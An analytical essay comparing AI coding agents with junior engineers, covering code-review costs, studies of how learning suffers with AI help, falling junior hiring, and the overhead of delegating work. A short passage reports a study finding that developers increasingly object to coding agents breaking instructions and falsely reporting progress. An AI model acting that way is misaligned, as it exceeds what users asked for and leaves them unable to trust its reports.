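A reader's comment under Newport's article describes what happens when someone doesn't skip the review. A former engineering manager who had gone back to programming used Claude to fix a nasty bug in an unfamiliar part of a project. The model produced a fix immediately, but the engineer spent several days reviewing it. After a few adjustments, it passed a strict code review without trouble. A week later, the engineer could barely explain the fix to a manager. The model had done very well by the usual measures, but nearly all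 the time went into C, and the engineer still didn't understand the code.

Ptacek replies to this kind of complaint that reading other people's code is part of the job, and that human developers also produce chaos on a deadline. His reply works when the alternative is a junior, whose code the engineer didn't write either, but not when she could have done the task herself, because she would have come to understand the code by writing it.

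A model can also help the reviewer read the code. *PR review when everyone has LLMs* (2026) describes a reviewer who used to ask authors how their code worked and now sees no point in asking, because a model can almost always answer. That could shorten C considerably, though the reviewer has to decide how far to trust the model's explanation. Other readers of Newport's article had no complaints. One, who mostly starts new projects, had built several products with Claude Code since the start of the year. They ran fine, and a few made money. This developer has a second model review the first one's work and lets the model fix bugs that reach users. New projects have little existing code for a model to misunderstand, so this experience may not carry over to a large, messy codebase.

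### When a junior passes on a wrong answer

Glyph's last reason concerns a team in which Alice, a senior engineer, knows the system and Bob, a junior, is still learning it. Bob used to bring his questions to Alice, but now he asks a model first. This saves Alice some time when the answer is right, and wastes only Bob's time when it is wrong and he notices. If he doesn't notice, he builds on the mistake and eventually asks Alice a more confused question than the one he started with. She then has to find out what he believes and correct it, sometimes while he defends the model's answer, so checking now takes up two people's time.

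Suppose that Alice needs five minutes to answer a question and an hour to untangle a misunderstanding. If Bob asks a model instead, he saves her time only if fewer than one answer in 12 misleads him, assuming the other answers are right. He will be misled less often if the model is better or if he is more skilled.

Enthusiasts mostly agree that this happens and blame the way people use the tools. Willison complains about juniors who submit giant, untested pull requests, and tells engineers not to submit code they haven't reviewed themselves. *PR review when everyone has LLMs* repeats another programmer's advice not to be a "meat proxy", a person who just passes on what a model wrote. Such rules help when Bob is careless, but not when he has read the answer carefully and can't see what is wrong with it.

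### What a better model changes

As P rises, the engineer has fewer drafts to repair. If each repair takes 20 minutes, the average repair time per task falls from 10 minutes when half the drafts are right to 1 minute when 95% are. Juniors also get fewer misleading answers, and fewer attempts lose time, so there are fewer of them to forget.

Checking time falls more slowly, because she doesn't know in advance which drafts are wrong. Lijo models checking as a search in which a fault takes κ minutes to find on average. If q is the share of drafts with a fault, a worker who weighs the costs correctly should check each draft for

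V = κ ln(q/q†)

minutes. Here q† is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time, and it equals κ divided by the difference between the cost of a missed fault and the cost of repairing it now. In Lijo's example, finding a fault takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten and missing it costs ten hours, so q† is about 0.85%. She should then check for about 20 minutes when half the drafts are faulty and for nine when one in 20 is. Errors have become ten times rarer, but checking still takes almost half as long as before. To be 95% confident that she can stop checking altogether, she would need 352 checked drafts in a row without a fault.

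In the same model, if she remembers errors as ten times rarer than they are, she can appear to save 12 minutes per task while losing about 34 once someone has dealt with the faults she missed. If she believes errors are ten times more common than they are, she loses only seven minutes. These numbers depend on simple assumptions, such as at most one important fault per draft. When Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer of financial briefs, the reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, instead of checking a little less as errors became rarer. It did skip checks when told that errors were rarer than they were, and it let more errors through.

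A fall in measured checking time may mean only that people have stopped checking the code. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a "Verification Tax", the cost of testing, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. The paper warns that the value can be low because people skipped tests or approved code without reading it.

The kinds of faults matter as well as their number. Tang and colleagues found that developers' objections to agents became less frequent between September 2024 and April 2026, but that a growing share concerned agents breaking instructions and falsely reporting progress. A compiler catches neither, so the engineer has to compare the result with what she asked for, even if the code runs without errors.

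A higher P saves the least time on understanding the code. The former manager's bug fix was nearly right from the start, and a perfect one would have taken almost as long to read. Whether anyone needs to spend that time depends on the code. Newport's engineer has gone back to writing most of his code by hand, but still uses models for tests and for scripts he will run once and throw away.

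## The case that a junior engineer is also an investment

In the date filter example, the junior cost the company almost four times as much as the model, but comparing one task at a time leaves out what she learned. If she stays, the company eventually gets an experienced engineer as well as the filter.

*Generative AI Is Not Going To Build Your Engineering Team For You* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay by the engineer Charity Majors, who calls software "an apprenticeship industry". Majors argues that people learn the work mostly by doing it, whatever they studied, so anyone who wants more senior engineers has to employ juniors first.

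### A sum over several years

To include the training, add up what the junior costs and returns in each year she might stay. In year t, let v be the value of her work, w her pay and D the hours of the experienced engineer's time that she takes up, with s now the cost of one of those hours. If she stays from one year to the next with probability r, the company can expect the hire to be worth

Σ rᵗ⁻¹ (vₜ − wₜ − sDₜ)

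A junior engineer's work is worth what the company would otherwise pay to get it done. In her first year, that may be little more than the cost of a model and someone to check and fix its code.

Suppose the junior's pay starts at $100,000, roughly the $1 a minute assumed earlier, and the engineer still costs $2 a minute, or $120 an hour. The junior takes up 300 hours of the engineer's time in the first year, 150 in the second, 50 in the third and almost none after that. Each year she has a one in five chance of leaving for another employer. The amounts below are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

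| Year | Value of her work | Her pay | Engineer's time | Net | Chance she is still there | Expected net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 36 | −76 | 100% | −76.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 110 | 18 | −28 | 80% | −22.4 |
| 3 | 160 | 125 | 6 | +29 | 64% | +18.6 |
| 4 | 200 | 140 | 0 | +60 | 51% | +30.7 |
| 5 | 210 | 150 | 0 | +60 | 41% | +24.6 |
| Total | | | | +45 | | −24.5 |

If the junior engineer were certain to stay for five years, the company would gain $45,000, although it would be down $104,000 after two years. Allowing for the risk that she leaves, the company expects to lose about $25,000. The hire breaks even only if her yearly chance of leaving is below about 12%.

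The gain also depends on her pay rising more slowly than the value of her work. If other employers bid her pay up to that value, the company won't recover its early losses, however long she stays.

### Whether AI makes the bet better or worse

Yegge's 2024 essay *The Death of the Junior Developer* is pessimistic about junior roles. In the passages quoted by BMann Consulting, he calls it a bad year to be "a junior anything", including a writer, editor, lawyer or programmer. Willison mentions one of Yegge's stories, in which GPT-4o produced a tempting proposal that would have done lasting damage and that only a senior engineer with a deep understanding of the problem could catch. In an October 2024 discussion, *The Death of the Junior Developer, and Other Lessons Learned*, Yegge (2024) explained more generally that senior developers gain most from the tools because they can break up large problems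 and check the model's code.

By March 2025, when he wrote *Revenge of the junior developer*, Yegge had changed his mind about who would lose out. He expected companies to need about $50,000 more per developer per year to pay for agents, and to cut staff to cover it. He thought they would keep the juniors, who were cheaper and, in his experience, more eager to take up AI, while many of his senior friends had barely touched it. He admits that he hadn't expected this a year earlier.

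The two essays depend on different abilities. A junior who loves using agents may still fail to spot a tempting but damaging proposal, so her lower pay saves money only on tasks where mistakes are easy to see. The later essay also values juniors for what they cost and produce now, and doesn't address Majors's argument about training.

In *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better* (December 2025), the programmer Kent Beck calls the period when a junior costs more than she returns the "valley of regret". If 20% of juniors leave each year, 36% are gone before the end of a 24-month valley (1 − 0.8²). If AI shortens the valley to nine months, about 15% leave before it ends (1 − 0.8^0.75). As an example of how this might happen, Beck describes a junior who used to spend three hours working out which programming interface to use. She now spends 20 minutes judging options that the model has found, and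 uses the time she saves to ask how else she could have done the task, what the trade-offs are and which tests are missing.

If faster learning lets her skip the second year in the table and go straight to third-year work, the expected loss of $25,000 becomes a gain of about $41,000. But better models also make her early work less valuable, because the company could get it done more cheaply without her. If her first-year work is worth $20,000 instead of $60,000, the gain shrinks to about $1,000. Beck counts the faster learning but not the cheaper alternative to her work. One reader replied that teams that use juniors mainly for drudgery will probably need fewer of them.

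The nine months are an assumption too. Beck reports watching juniors use AI well but gives no measurements, and he warns that juniors won't progress faster unless managers deliberately make room for learning. He also sells coaching on the subject, and a company that makes an AI code reviewer sponsored the essay. Another reader doubted that models could teach design skills, such as keeping the parts of a program independent, because models so often get design wrong themselves.

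### Models improve too

An enthusiast can reply that models also improve while a junior learns. Beck puts the traditional training period at two years, and in the two years to early 2026 Claude models went from completing tasks of a few minutes to completing tasks of several hours. Engineers got that improvement without mentoring anyone, and their employers don't lose it when someone leaves for another job.

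However, her own corrections contribute little to it. If she explains the permission rule for the invoice export to a junior, the junior will probably remember it next month. An agent that starts a new session without the earlier conversation won't have the rule unless it finds it in the code or she has written it down. Teams do record such rules in instruction files that agents read before they start work.

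*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested a related type of file, called a skill, that sets out good practice in a technical area such as automated deployment. The researchers ran coding agents on the same tasks with and without the relevant skill and checked each requirement separately. The result was the same with and without the skill in 2,711 of 3,920 pairs (69%), and for most skills the average effect was close to zero. A skill for a configuration library helped because it listed specific operations that the agent often left out. Others did harm because they covered a whole field when the task needed only a small part of it.

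These were general guides. A note about one company's invoice permissions may well help more, because it contains facts that a model can't have learned elsewhere. But the result is a reason to doubt that writing down general advice helps an agent the way mentoring helps a junior engineer.

The value of training a junior engineer depends on whether companies will still need human judgement by the time a junior hired now has acquired it. If models improve so much that nobody needs to check their code, a company has little reason to train future seniors. If models improve but companies still need someone who can recognise a bad design, that person becomes more valuable, and today's juniors are the people who could learn to do it.

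### What people learn when a model writes the code

Beck's argument depends on juniors learning faster with AI. Experiments so far show that people often learn less from a task when a model helps with it, though how they use the model seems to matter a great deal.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave undergraduates at the University of New South Wales three short programming tasks in C. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 could use ChatGPT-4.5 and 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off. The researchers assigned students at random but balanced the groups by gender. Afterwards, the students answered ten questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and answered them again two days later.

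| Average result | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Time on the tasks | 16 min | 24 min |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The gap in recall didn't widen significantly over the two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less at the start rather than forgotten faster. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because some questions were about the students' own submissions. Immediately after the session, 85% of the web-search group could accurately recall a line of their code, against 48% of the ChatGPT group. Forgetting a line that ChatGPT wrote doesn't necessarily mean a student failed to learn C. The ChatGPT users also spent a third less time on the tasks, and they had no chance during the experiment to use the eight minutes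 they saved for the kind of questions Beck recommends.

Other classroom results are milder. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier experiment in which AI help improved beginners' Python code without significantly affecting what they retained, either immediately or a week later. *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025) reports on two groups of students who took turns using ChatGPT on two assignments. The groups' scores on questions about programming concepts didn't differ significantly after one assignment, and the ChatGPT users scored slightly higher after the other.

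A randomized study from Anthropic more closely resembles learning on the job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with the library, and half of them could ask a GPT-4o chat assistant that could produce the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary, a statistically significant difference. The assisted group took about 23 minutes on the tasks and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

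The largest gap was on questions about debugging, which is finding out why code fails. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned more because of this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues more generally that people acquire a skill partly through the effort a task takes, so an assistant that removes the effort can also remove the learning. Debugging is also much of what an engineer does when she checks and fixes a model's code. A junior who hands all her errors to a model may therefore get less practice at the work her seniors most need her to take over.

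Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the assisted programmers by how they used the model.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
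| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked about concepts scored almost as well as the unassisted group and finished slightly sooner. This supports Beck's distinction between using AI to learn and using it to finish a task. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway.

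More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience and only four had three years or less, so they weren't typical juniors. The study shows what happens when programmers meet something unfamiliar, as juniors do more often. Participants used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, since users don't have to think as much about what to ask.

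None of these experiments followed people for months or gave them a senior colleague. To counter the problem, Adrian Harwood, who runs research software engineering at the University of Manchester, never gives juniors a project alone and has seniors review their pull requests, including code written with AI (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline*). This probably protects their learning, but it also keeps D high.

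### Companies are hiring fewer juniors

Companies appear to be making fewer of these investments. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, and ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

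Software development is among the occupations most exposed to AI. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* showed large employment declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for older developers. Across exposed occupations, the declines among young people came mostly from companies hiring fewer of them rather than letting more of them go.

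Critics point out that interest rates began rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and that technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test the interest-rate explanation by adjusting for how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rates. For young workers, the adjustment narrows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But their measure of rate sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

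The economists test the over-hiring explanation by leaving out technology firms or computer occupations, and the gap barely shrinks. They think this also counts against blaming a 2022 tax change that stopped companies from immediately deducting software development costs. The test is good evidence that the pattern extends beyond software, but over-hiring and the tax change could still explain much of the fall within software. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a February note by the same economists, attributes the steep decline for young software developers to several causes. When they adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the gap for exposed young workers becomes significant only in 2024, so at least part of the earlier fall has other causes.

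The pandemic also explains part of the longer trend. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, to about nine points. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The pattern is also much weaker in a national survey, where young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind by about two percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their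 results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations, using résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. The May 2026 version uses data up to early 2025. It classes 10,433 firms as adopters because they had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work. Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. Within the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment showed no break. Again, slower hiring explains most of the fall.

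To rule out interest rates as an explanation, Hosseini and Lichtinger checked whether junior employment at adopters responds differently to unexpected changes in monetary policy, and found no evidence that it does. They also compared juniors with juniors in the same industry, which should remove the effect of a boom and bust common to all technology firms, but not of one concentrated in the firms that later adopted AI.

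Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment began to fall in early 2023, about a year before the first widely used agents. They suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon, though they can't test this directly. If so, the fall reflects what managers believed about the break-even condition, not whether the tools met it, and hiring could recover if the managers were wrong. The fall may be less general than these two studies suggest, since Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on the number of engineers, though their estimate doesn't rule out a sizeable loss.

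### Why a firm may stop training while the industry needs it

When the junior in the table leaves after two years, another company gets the benefit of her training in her third, fourth and fifth years, or she gets part of it herself through higher pay. If she keeps programming, the hire is worth a combined $45,000 to everyone involved, but her first employer still expects to lose $25,000. A company can therefore do better by letting others train juniors and hiring them later, but if every company does this, there will be no trained engineers to hire.

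The junior could solve the problem by accepting lower pay while she learns. Using the table's figures, her employer would break even if she earned about $75,000 in the first year instead of $100,000. But companies seem to have cut the number of juniors instead of their pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no clear link between an occupation's exposure to AI and the starting pay of its young recruits.

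Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, work out what happens next in a mathematical model. Each firm has a fixed number of tasks to divide between juniors and seniors. Every year a share q of the juniors acquire the skills of a senior, a share d of the seniors leave, and a share e of the juniors leave. For the number of seniors to stay constant, those who leave must equal the juniors who qualify and stay, so the industry needs

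juniors per senior = d / ((1 − e)q)

If 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave each year, and a quarter of the remaining juniors qualify as seniors, then replacing the seniors who leave takes 0.1/(0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5 juniors per senior, or one junior for every two seniors.

Productivity doesn't appear in this ratio. A tool that makes everyone faster may change how many engineers a firm needs, but in the long run it doesn't change the mix of juniors and seniors. But in the short run, the seniors a firm already has can complete more of its tasks, so it stops hiring juniors. A few years later, some of those seniors have left, too few juniors have qualified to replace them, and the firm rushes to hire juniors again. If the change in productivity is large enough, hiring can swing several times before it settles. Juniors who start during a freeze get little work or training, while those who come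 after them benefit from the shortage of seniors.

Managers in this model consider future profits but still freeze junior hiring. In the basic version, any firm can hire outside seniors who are as good as its own, so hiring fewer juniors today doesn't affect its future profits. Friebel and colleagues also consider a version in which seniors are more productive at their own firm because they know its systems. Firms then promote only from within, and a freeze reduces their later value. A company with an old, unusual codebase therefore has more reason to keep training juniors than one that uses standard tools.

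If faster learning doubles q in the example, the industry needs only one junior for every four seniors. Beck could therefore be right that each junior is a better bet, and companies could still permanently reduce the number they hire.

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", because in ten years nobody would have learned anything. Friebel and colleagues quote him, and in their model every firm could agree with him and still stop hiring juniors. Like Garman and Majors, they assume that companies will keep needing senior engineers.

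## What it costs to hand a task over

The comparison between a model and a junior depends on how much time an experienced engineer spends on other people's work. The date filter example used an invented figure of 30 minutes per task. If the real figure is much smaller, using a model saves little time. If it is large, a model reduces only the overhead of working with people, and the overhead of delegating at all remains.

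### Teaching newcomers and keeping everyone informed

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Someone who knows the project has to stop working on it to teach each newcomer, so the time spent on training grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. People whose work depends on one another's also have to keep talking. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs among five people and 45 among ten.

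Most teams avoid much of the time that one-to-one conversations would take by talking as a group. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) studied software engineers at a large online retailer in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*. Each team met for ten to fifteen minutes a day. A typical team had seven members, or 21 pairs. A ten-minute meeting takes 70 minutes of their combined time, while separate ten-minute conversations between all the pairs would take 420.

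A newcomer can also change how the existing members work together. The retailer's teams usually met by video if even one member sat elsewhere. When a new hire had to sit in another building, the original teammates still sat together but gave each other 1.71 fewer comments per code change than teammates whose new colleague didn't split the team. Only 16 teams went through this, and the difference could be due to chance.

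An engineer who directs five agents has five working relationships to manage, while a team of six people has 15, provided the agents' tasks are independent. If two agents change the same part of the codebase, she has to divide the work between them beforehand or resolve the conflict afterwards. An agent can read a codebase in minutes, so it needs much less of the teaching that Brooks described, at least for what the code can show.

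### What experienced engineers give up to help

The best available measurement of what engineers give up to help colleagues comes from the retailer. Before the pandemic, some of its teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked from home and this difference disappeared. Emanuel and colleagues compared how the two kinds of team changed, using records of 1,055 engineers and about 174,000 comments from coworkers on their code.

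While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team received 23.9% more comments on each change than those on split teams. Most of this advantage disappeared when the offices closed, as the comments they received fell by 18.3% relative to the split teams, or about 1.5 per change. The loss was largest for engineers with less than 16 months at the company, who lost about two comments per change, and for those under 29, who lost about two and a half. It was also slightly larger, at 21% to 23%, for comments that a classifier trained on engineers' ratings labelled as helpful, well explained or likely to improve the code.

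Giving this help reduced the experienced engineers' own output. Those who had been at the company for at least 16 months made 0.76 fewer changes a month to the main codebase if they sat with their team, a large difference given that engineers of all levels on such teams averaged 1.71. When the offices closed, the experienced engineers who had sat with their team gained 0.58 changes a month relative to their counterparts on split teams. A similar gap opened when the company later required three office days a week. Engineers whose whole team was based at the same site then made 11.7% fewer changes than those on scattered teams, mainly because the experienced ones produced less.

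This suggests that delegation overhead can be large, but the study measures the effect of sitting near colleagues, which involves much besides delegation. The extra feedback came to only about 27 words per change. Typing that takes too little time to explain the lost output, so the engineers must have lost the time in other ways, such as reading code closely, explaining things at someone's desk or chatting. Newer engineers' output also rose by 0.30 changes a month when the offices closed. Emanuel and colleagues credit the skills these engineers had learned from earlier feedback, but fewer interruptions would explain it too. The "experienced" engineers were also experienced only by the standards of a company where the average engineer was 29 and had been there for 1.4 years.

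Some of the overhead had later benefits. Engineers who had sat with their teams before the closure were about three percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug afterwards, when everyone worked remotely and got similar amounts of feedback.

### How many workers one expert can support

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano proposed a model of organisations in which workers attempt problems and take the ones they can't solve to an expert. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simple version of it. Each worker spends one unit of time on one problem and solves it alone with probability q. Each unsolved problem takes h units of the expert's time, whether or not she turns out to know the answer. If she has n workers, she gets n(1 − q) questions, which take up hn(1 − q) of her time. She can therefore support

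n = 1/(h(1 − q))

workers before she has no time left.

Suppose a junior needs three hours for a task like the date filter and finishes half of such tasks without help, and the expert takes 20 minutes to answer each question. One unit of time is then three hours, h is 1/9, and the expert can support 1/(1/9 × 1/2) = 18 juniors. This is unrealistically high because the formula leaves out the time she spends briefing them and reading the work that went well. If every task takes 30 minutes of her time, as in the earlier example, she can support only six.

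Suppose she gives the tasks to an agent that succeeds just as often but takes ten minutes per attempt. In three hours it attempts 18 tasks and needs help with nine, and helping takes her the full three hours. A single agent keeps her as busy as 18 juniors did. If she adds a second agent, it will attempt another 18 tasks, but she can't help with any of its failures unless she neglects the first agent's.

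Ide and Talamàs build this limit into their model of an economy with AI. They assume computing is plentiful compared with human time, partly because models produce output an estimated 10 to 100 times faster than people. Experts then can't attend to every agent, so some agents work without human help. In the model, an agent that fails without help produces nothing. A coding agent can do worse by producing faulty code that looks finished.

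Experts become very productive when they can solve the problems that agents can't. Suppose an expert can solve 90% of problems. If she works alone, she attempts one problem every three hours. If she supports agents that solve half of their problems, she gets nine questions in those three hours and can answer 7.2 of them on average. Ide and Talamàs therefore find that agents able to work on their own mainly benefit the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only give advice mainly benefits the least knowledgeable.

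Better agents don't reduce her workload in this model, because companies respond by giving her more agents. If agents could solve 80% of problems alone, she could support 45 attempts every three hours instead of 18, but she would still get nine questions. The questions would also be harder, because the agents would have handled the easier ones, and she could answer only 4.5 of them.

In Garicano's model, workers know when they need help. If an agent doesn't reliably know, the engineer has to check everything it produces. The table shows how many tasks she can oversee in an eight-hour day. It uses the times from the date filter, which are five minutes to write an instruction, five to check the result and 20 to repair a faulty one.

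| Tasks the agent gets right alone | If she deals only with failures | If she also instructs and checks every task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 24 |
| 80% | 120 | 34 |
| 95% | 480 | 44 |
| 100% | No limit | 48 |

Someone who deals only with failures can oversee ten times as many tasks if her agent is right 95% of the time instead of 50%. If she has to instruct the agent and check its work on every task, the same improvement less than doubles the number she can oversee. A company that wants the larger gain has to reduce the time she spends on successful tasks.

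### What a model removes and what it leaves

An agent eliminates much of the waiting. At the retailer, a colleague's comment on a code change took 16 hours on average to arrive, even on teams that sat together. An agent replies in minutes and doesn't need a meeting. But if the company still requires a colleague to approve the change, that approval takes as long as before.

Delegating to an agent also removes the need for tact. Engineers at the retailer who sat near their teammates asked 48% more follow-up questions about comments on their code, and this difference disappeared when the offices closed. Apparently some people don't ask questions when it feels awkward. When engineers lost the chance to sit with their teams, women got feedback from 15% fewer people per code change, while the number for men stayed about the same. An engineer can ask an agent the same question five times, reject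 its work bluntly or change her mind at midnight without worrying about its feelings or morale.

Someone who hands a task to an agent still has to decide what she wants. *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, a January 2026 blog post by ezyang, gives the example of a person who asks an agent for a calculator that runs in a text terminal. She would probably be annoyed if the agent also built automated tests, crash reporting and usage tracking. But if she planned to release the program to users, leaving out the tests would be negligent. Usage tracking might suit a company's internal tool but would be badly out of place in a free program that runs only on the user's own computer. The request is the same in every case, and a senior engineer knows what to build because she knows what the program is for.

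Skycak makes a similar point about people in *An LLM is like a Well-Read, Skilled Junior*. A capable junior given a senior's project with little coaching may finish it and be pleased with the result without having solved the actual problem. Skycak also writes that AI tools fail on any unusual code, but this is no longer true of coding agents. They still need context, though, because even an excellent programmer can't build the right thing without knowing what it is for.

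ezyang considers three ways in which a model might get the context it needs, and each has its own cost:

- The engineer could write it all down. She would have to do this again for every project, which adds to the time she spends on instructions.
- The agent could go and find it, as a newly hired senior engineer does by reading documents, asking people questions and doing small tasks first. Some of the information exists only in people's heads, so the agent would have to interrupt them, and the waiting would return.
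- The agent could learn on the job over months. It would then have to wait for experience just as a person does, since nobody can learn from releasing a feature until it has been released.

An agent working on the invoice export may well find the permission rule in neighbouring code. But it can't find out that the largest customer's accountants reject any spreadsheet without a tax number if a salesperson heard this on the phone and never wrote it down. A junior developer won't know this on her first day either, but she may overhear it at lunch.

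ezyang expects the length of task that agents can complete to stop following its past trend once the necessary context exceeds what the software around the model can supply. That is a forecast, and agents have become better at finding context on their own, judging by Anthropic's report that Claude can now work out a method for an underspecified problem. Still, an engineer can't save the time it takes to decide what she wants by using a better programmer, whether human or artificial.

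### Delegating in a language you don't know

Quispe and Xu put the engineer's own ability into a mathematical model of delegation. A developer can hand a share λ of a task to an agent with competence z. The agent's part is worth λaz, where a is her general ability to specify a task, break it into parts and verify the result. Let v be the value of what she would produce without the agent, κ the cost of verifying its work and r its fee. Leaving out a further term for risk, she gains

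λ(az − v) − κ − r

by delegating. Because a multiplies z, even the best agent is worth nothing to someone who can't specify or verify anything.

Suppose a developer is programming in a language she barely knows, so v is only 10. The agent's competence is 50, it does 80% of the work, and its fee is 1. If her ability is 0.6 and verifying costs her 10, she gains 0.8 × (0.6 × 50 − 10) − 10 − 1 = 5. A weaker developer with an ability of 0.4, for whom verifying costs 12, loses 5. If the agent's competence rises to 80, the weaker developer gains 4.6 and the stronger one gains 19.4. The better agent helps both developers but widens the gap between them from 10 to 14.8.

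The assumption that ability multiplies competence is probably too strict for simple tasks. Someone who has never programmed can click a date filter and check whether it shows the right invoices. She is much less likely to notice if the invoice export ignores permissions.

To test the model, Quispe and Xu looked at which programming languages 5,346 developers used in their public GitHub work before and after adopting Claude Code, comparing early adopters with later ones. Early adopters had used an average of 0.9 languages a month, which is low because it includes months without any public work. In the month of adoption, they used 2.5 more languages than expected, including about 1.2 they hadn't used since at least the start of 2024. The increase shrank to 1.2 languages after one month and 0.7 after two.

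When Quispe and Xu excluded every commit that credited Claude as a co-author, about two-thirds of the initial increase remained. The developers seem to have worked on the new code themselves too, although some of the remaining commits may have involved AI without crediting it.

Developers may have adopted the agent because of a new project in an unfamiliar language, and this is harder to rule out. Activity began to rise in the month before adoption, and the increase was largest in the adoption month, as it would be if a new project caused both the adoption and the rise in activity. Quispe and Xu found no effect when they pretended that everyone had adopted a year earlier, which makes a long-running trend unlikely but doesn't rule out a new project. They describe their results as associations and say that settling the question would take an outside event, such as a price change, that led people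 to adopt at a time they hadn't chosen.

The results also leave untested the assumption that delegation needs the developer's own ability. As the model predicts, developers who had used few languages started more new ones. Among the more active half of developers, these specialists started about one new language each in the adoption month, compared with 0.3 for those who already used many. But the model also predicts that abler developers expand more. Quispe and Xu used the number of earlier commits as a proxy for ability and found the opposite, with specialists who had few earlier commits starting 2.4 new languages. The proxy is poor because a developer with a short public record has more languages that can look new.

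The data also don't show how long developers spent instructing the agent or whether they verified the code. A Python programmer who publishes a program in Rust may have tested it thoroughly or may not have known what to look for. The study is good evidence that people delegate work in languages they don't normally use, but it can't show that doing so takes little time or effort.

### One engineer instead of four

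In August and September 2025, the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco tried delegating most of a team's work to AI agents. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how one engineer built a digital signature service that the bank had planned for four people over 18 weeks. The engineer finished it in nine weeks, using one agent to work out requirements, another to write detailed specifications and two to write code. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI-written code at the first review without changing its structure, and testers found one defect before release and none afterwards.

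Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute most of the gain in speed to the engineer working without human teammates rather than to faster coding. A question that crossed from product design to architecture or security used to take days to answer, because several people had to find a time to meet. With agents in those roles, the engineer could get an answer within a single working session. This is the communication overhead Brooks described, since a team of four has six pairs of people who may need to talk and one engineer has none. But the time from starting a piece of work to delivering it stayed at 15 to 20 days, because the work still had to wait for other people's tests and approvals.

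Specifying the work became the engineer's main job. Vague specifications led to unusable code whichever tool wrote it. The most common problem was an older system whose behaviour nobody had documented. The agents' code broke its undocumented rules, and repairing the code took more work than writing a fuller specification would have. The engineer had eight years of experience, four of them at the bank, and could often supply such rules from memory. The agents worked alone only on routine parts such as message queues, while the engineer closely supervised their work on the business rules.

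The size of the gain is uncertain. One engineer finished in nine weeks what was planned to take 72 person-weeks, which is eight times as much work. But the paper also reports that the four-person team usually delivered four or five features in 12 weeks, while the lone engineer delivered five in nine. By that comparison, output per person was 5.3 to 6.7 times as high. The paper also reports that hours of effort per "complexity point", a score that the bank's software gives each piece of work, fell from 8.93 to 2.2. It calls this a 51% fall, but those figures give 75%. Elsewhere it gives 2.2 as the number of points per hour, which would make the fall 95%.

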